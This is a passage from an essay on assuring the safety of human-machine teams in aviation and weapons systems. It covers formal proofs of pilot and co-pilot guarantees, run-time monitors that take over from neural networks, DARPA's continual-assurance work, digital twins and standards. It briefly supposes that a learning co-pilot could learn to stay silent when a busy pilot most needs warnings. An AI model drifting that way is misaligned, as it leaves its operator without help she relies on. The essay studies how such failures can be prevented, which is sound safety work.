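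If the software is wrong 2% of the time and the pilot misses 5% of those errors, the team hits the wrong vehicle in 0.1% of cases, which just meets the target. If a tired pilot misses 40% of the errors, the rate rises to 0.8%, eight times the target, even though the software has not changed.

The claim about the pilot therefore needs evidence as good as the evidence about the software. By the 3/n rule, pilots would have to catch all 60 errors in a test with 60 planted errors to support the 95% figure. If they missed three, they would have caught 95% of the errors in the test, but their true miss rate could be as high as 12%.

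Researchers call the entries in the last column *defeaters*. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies them and uses an assurance case for a system that decides whether small drones may fly. The system considers the operator's qualifications, the mission and the weather. It is sensible to consider qualifications, but they are weak evidence of how someone will behave on a given day, as the Uber crash showed.

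An assurance case can be well organized and still be wrong. Its writers usually want approval, and a reader may not notice a defeater they left out. The case also holds only under its stated conditions. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude that assurance is "not once and for all". They also warn that handing control to a person can cause failures, so a designer cannot treat operator takeover as a complete solution.

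### Proving properties of the whole team

For simple enough systems, engineers can use proof instead of sampling. A *formal model* describes the system in logic, and a program called a model checker searches it for any sequence of events that would break a stated rule. Most such models include only machines, but the AHMIIAS project, which Collins Aerospace and others carried out with NASA, also included the pilot.

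Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, applied the method to a future air taxi with one pilot and an autonomous co-pilot. They took the division of roles from crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. The co-pilot may warn and recommend, but it waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot makes the final decision. The paper describes two scenarios, one in which tall buildings make satellite positioning unreliable and another in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad.

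The researchers then wrote down what each part of the team guarantees. The co-pilot keeps using the current position sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable alternative is available. The pilot answers every warning with "agree" or "disagree". Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that nobody can really place requirements on a human, so they put the word "requirements" in quotation marks.

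A tool proved nine properties of the team from these guarantees. One is that the sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. Another is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot has disagreed, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable one was available.

This proof applies to the team only if the real co-pilot meets its guarantees. The researchers had written the co-pilot as a set of rules, so they translated them into a form a second checker could read. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing.

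Modelling, checking and simulation found nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the requirements for the human. For example, the co-pilot recommended a new sensor without checking that it was reliable, a mistake that a few test flights could miss.

One of the errors, a wrongly declared variable, made the proof misleading because the checker confirmed properties that should have failed. The two halves of the proof also do not match exactly. The team model relied on a "recommended sensor", which the actual co-pilot did not have, so the researchers checked the nearest equivalent.

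The largest assumption is that the pilot always responds. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) let the modelled pilot stay silent in a later version, and two of the team's requirements failed. One was that the pilot responds. The other failure was more serious because the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor while a reliable one was available.

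In the new design, the co-pilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds and the size of the error meets a set condition. The formal model was put to good use here, since it helped the designers find the gap before anyone flew. The change also authorises the machine to do what had been a human duty.

Ganeriwala and colleagues also let the co-pilot learn when a pilot wants warnings about small errors. It gained a point when its choice matched the pilot's preference and lost one otherwise. The pilot in these trials was a script with a fixed threshold for warnings. A real pilot may dismiss a warning because she is busy, and the co-pilot could then learn to stay quiet when she most needs help. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the original team also added a learning function and proved that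 each requirement still held. But those requirements do not cover whether a busy pilot's answers reflect what she wants.

Real people also do things that a model leaves out. For example, a model in which the pilot can only agree, disagree or say nothing doesn't cover a pilot who takes over because the machine is slow. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a test pilot who sometimes took over while the aircraft was taxiing correctly, apparently out of impatience, because it accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. The researchers inferred this afterwards from tests run for another purpose, so they may have misread his motive.

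### Monitors that can take over

The AHMIIAS co-pilot is small enough for such proofs, and so are some neural networks. One example in Cofer's 2023 talk is a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. A checker confirmed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction. The checker also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

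A network that interprets camera images is usually far too large for this. Engineers can instead add a *run-time monitor*, a component that checks the system as it runs and triggers a safe response when the system is about to cross a limit. The network normally controls the vehicle, and a simpler controller takes over when the monitor detects a problem.

Cofer's team built a safety system for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Separate programs make the same estimate from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and the system uses whichever estimate has the smallest uncertainty. It then predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked, and chooses whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and avoids needless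 stops on a runway.

To test the monitor, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer the aircraft in the afternoon, when the shadows fall differently. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is a stronger test than a run with a good network, where the monitor might not have needed to intervene.

A monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything but is no longer safe. Suppose an aircraft taxis towards the edge of the pavement at 10 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to respond, then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before the brakes respond and another 25 before it stops, so the monitor must act at least 30 metres from the edge. At half the speed,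 about 9 metres is enough.

On a wet surface, the brakes might be only half as strong. The aircraft would then need 55 metres to stop, and a monitor that still acted at 30 metres would let it cross the edge at about 7 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model.

A major advantage of monitors is that they do not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace the network without repeating the monitor's safety proof. This partly solves the problem of the count resetting to zero. Hobbs and colleagues add that there should still be some reason for confidence in the main controller itself.

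A monitor protects only against hazards that someone has foreseen. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a systematic search for these hazards in an AI autopilot that flies in formation. The monitor in that study prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. A good search will find more hazards than guesswork would, but nobody can prove that it has found them all.

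Cofer also asks whether the monitor and its backup can be simpler than the network. On a taxiway they can, because satellite positioning shows where the aircraft is without interpreting an image. For the pilot's software, a simple monitor could forbid a weapon release near any school on the map. It could not recognise a school bus, because a simple program that reliably did so would make the network unnecessary. Monitors are therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on position, speed and distance than to identifying objects.

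Monitors also rely on assumptions about people. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft without the student's help, which is the best case for a monitor.

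A conscious pilot may resist or disable a monitor that interrupts her. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that unnecessary or badly timed interventions disrupt pilots' work and their trust in the system. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking for a different reason, but this also removed the safeguard's protection.

A safety system can interrupt the operator less by adjusting a command instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a method for doing this on the same modified F-16 that flew the dogfights. The method blends the operator's command with a safe one, so the operator, whether human or AI, keeps partial control. A pilot may accept this more easily than a sudden takeover, but she could also find it harder to notice, and she needs to know when the aircraft isn't doing exactly what she asked.

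### DARPA's programme for continual assurance

Continual assurance, the symposium's third theme, is meant to keep the case for a system's safety up to date, which monitors do not do even though they keep the system within its limits. The symposium's organisers took the idea from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

The programme's first phase lasted 18 months, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) picks out three demonstrations:

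- On a small test aircraft at an airfield, the tools detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered round it. When something obscured the camera, they stopped the aircraft until it could safely go on. Cofer's monitor came from this part of the programme.
- On a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, a learned component separated ground from obstacles in laser measurements. The researchers had verified certain mathematical properties of their approach, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from its mathematical model.
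- An undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. It needed much less time and energy than before, and did in one mission what would usually take several.

These demonstrations provide some evidence that the approach works, because they covered quite different vehicles and two used real land vehicles. But DARPA's account contains no failure rates, and the undersea result is mostly about efficiency. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technology would be eligible for real-world deployment. The next steps he listed included covering more hazards and making the technology robust to changes in the environment.

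As DARPA describes them, none of the three tested whether a supervisor understood an intervention or responded well to it. Testing that would require a separate experiment, which is at least as important for a human-machine team.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes how the safety argument could change during operation. In a *dynamic assurance case*, the system calculates as it runs how confident engineers can be that particular safety properties hold. These figures supplement the evidence from the design stage. The researchers applied this method to an aviation platform with a neural network.

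In the pilot example, the air force had claimed that the software picks the wrong vehicle at most 2% of the time. Suppose analysts check 300 labels from the first month of service and find 12 errors, or 4%. If the true rate were 2%, they would find 12 or more errors only about 2% of the time. This result should be enough to reopen the case and perhaps to suspend the software on the roads concerned.

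The method works only if analysts can find out which labels were right. An aircraft on a taxiway can check its position estimate against satellite positioning within a fraction of a second, but after a strike, analysts may never learn what the vehicle was. If they can check only the easy cases, the error rate they calculate will be too low and the system will seem safer than it is.

Evidence about people also goes out of date, because new pilots replace those who took part in the trials and experienced ones may get used to accepting labels. A continual assurance case for the team would need regular tests of the pilots as well, and someone with the authority to withdraw approval when the results get worse, so that the air force doesn't just record the decline and keep using the system.

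### Digital twins

Another way to keep evidence current is a *digital twin*, a simulation of a particular system that is continually updated with data from the real one. The critical-loop book has a chapter on twins for human-swarm systems, in which people work with many robots at once. Twins suit swarms because a swarm's behaviour emerges from many small interactions, which makes it hard for designers to predict and for operators to follow.

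Suppose an operator has twelve drones searching for a missing walker and wants to send four of them into a valley. She first tests the order on the twin. Starting from the drones' latest positions and battery levels, the twin simulates the next half hour in a few seconds and shows that the other eight would leave a hillside unwatched for nine minutes. She can then send three instead, or accept the gap. Before the mission, the same twin could have run thousands of simulated searches with drone failures that would be expensive to arrange in reality.

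The reliability of the result depends on how closely the twin matches the swarm. If the drones fly at 15 metres per second and their data arrive four seconds late, each drone may be 60 metres from where the twin shows it. Such a twin could not show that the drones keep 50 metres apart, though it might be accurate enough for planning the search. A twin can also share a mistake with the software it is supposed to check, for example if both use the same wrong map.

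The operator is the hardest part to simulate because her clicks and response times are easy to record, but her understanding is not. A designer may therefore simulate an operator who reads every message and answers on time. Thousands of successful runs would then show only that the swarm is safe with that kind of operator. A more useful digital twin would include operators who are late, choose the wrong drone or ignore an alarm, at rates measured in real people, though it would still omit mistakes that nobody has yet seen an operator make.

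### What the standards cover

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, engineers rate hazards by severity and probability. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the standard falls short in making clear who is responsible for what a human-machine team does. It also argues that commanders who remain responsible will avoid systems they cannot trust, even advanced ones. The project aims to influence the standard's next version and the guidance for approving weapons under Directive 3000.09.

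CRUSER also claims that no current method connects the properties people want from a whole system with requirements that engineers can verify in software, particularly for human-machine teams. This is too strong as a general statement, since AHMIIAS connected them for one pilot and one rule-based co-pilot. But the link was imperfect even in that small example, and extending it to a team with a large neural network remains unsolved.

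*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, December 2025) proposes adding a human element to the usual risk equation, which lists what could go wrong, how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be. The paper multiplies this risk by a new term, *socio-technical alignment*, which ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means that the AI, its operators and the organisation work together well and reduce the risk, while a value above 1 means that they work together badly and increase it.

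Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. The usual equation would typically give a lower risk after these additions. But they point out that the additions also complicate the operators' job, and could increase the risk if nobody explains them or trains people to use them.

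This warning is sound, but the new term does not yet measure anything. Flehmig and colleagues assign it no values in their example and acknowledge that the example does not formally validate it. The upper limit of 2 also seems arbitrary. If a station starts at 1 and a new monitor cuts accidents by more than half, the equation cannot show an overall increase in risk, however badly the monitor confuses people.

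The term may also count the operators twice, because the likelihood of an accident already depends on whether they respond. A more direct method would be to measure how often they act correctly on the 200-second warning and put that rate into the ordinary equation.

Military and civil aviation face a similar problem. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues write that neural networks that control aircraft are difficult or impossible to certify under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. They propose combining assurance arguments with run-time monitors. The civilian drone standard ASTM F3269-17 already describes such monitors. According to Cofer's 2020 talk, the standard's developers hope that regulators will eventually let a supplier update the complex software behind an approved monitor without recertifying the whole vehicle.

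The EU's aviation safety agency published draft guidance on the networks themselves in February 2023, and an international committee has been developing a standard for them, AS6983. In the process Cofer outlined that year, developers first define the conditions in which the network will work and show that the training data represent them. They then test how the network handles new cases within those conditions, cases near their limits, and small disturbances. Finally, they show that the version installed on the aircraft still has these properties.

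Cofer thought that the industry could begin with networks whose failure would do little harm, or with simple ones that take a few numbers as input. He did not yet expect complex networks, such as those that interpret images, to meet the highest standards. The pilot's software is both complex and critical, so it is among the hardest to assure. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA, 2025) still lists the assurance of systems that use machine learning among the field's gaps.

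Nearly all the steps in Cofer's outline concern the network. Guidance for the whole team is less developed, and NASA is still working towards a research agenda for it in the report *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*. A supplier could therefore complete every step for the pilot's software without finding out how many wrong labels a tired pilot would stop.
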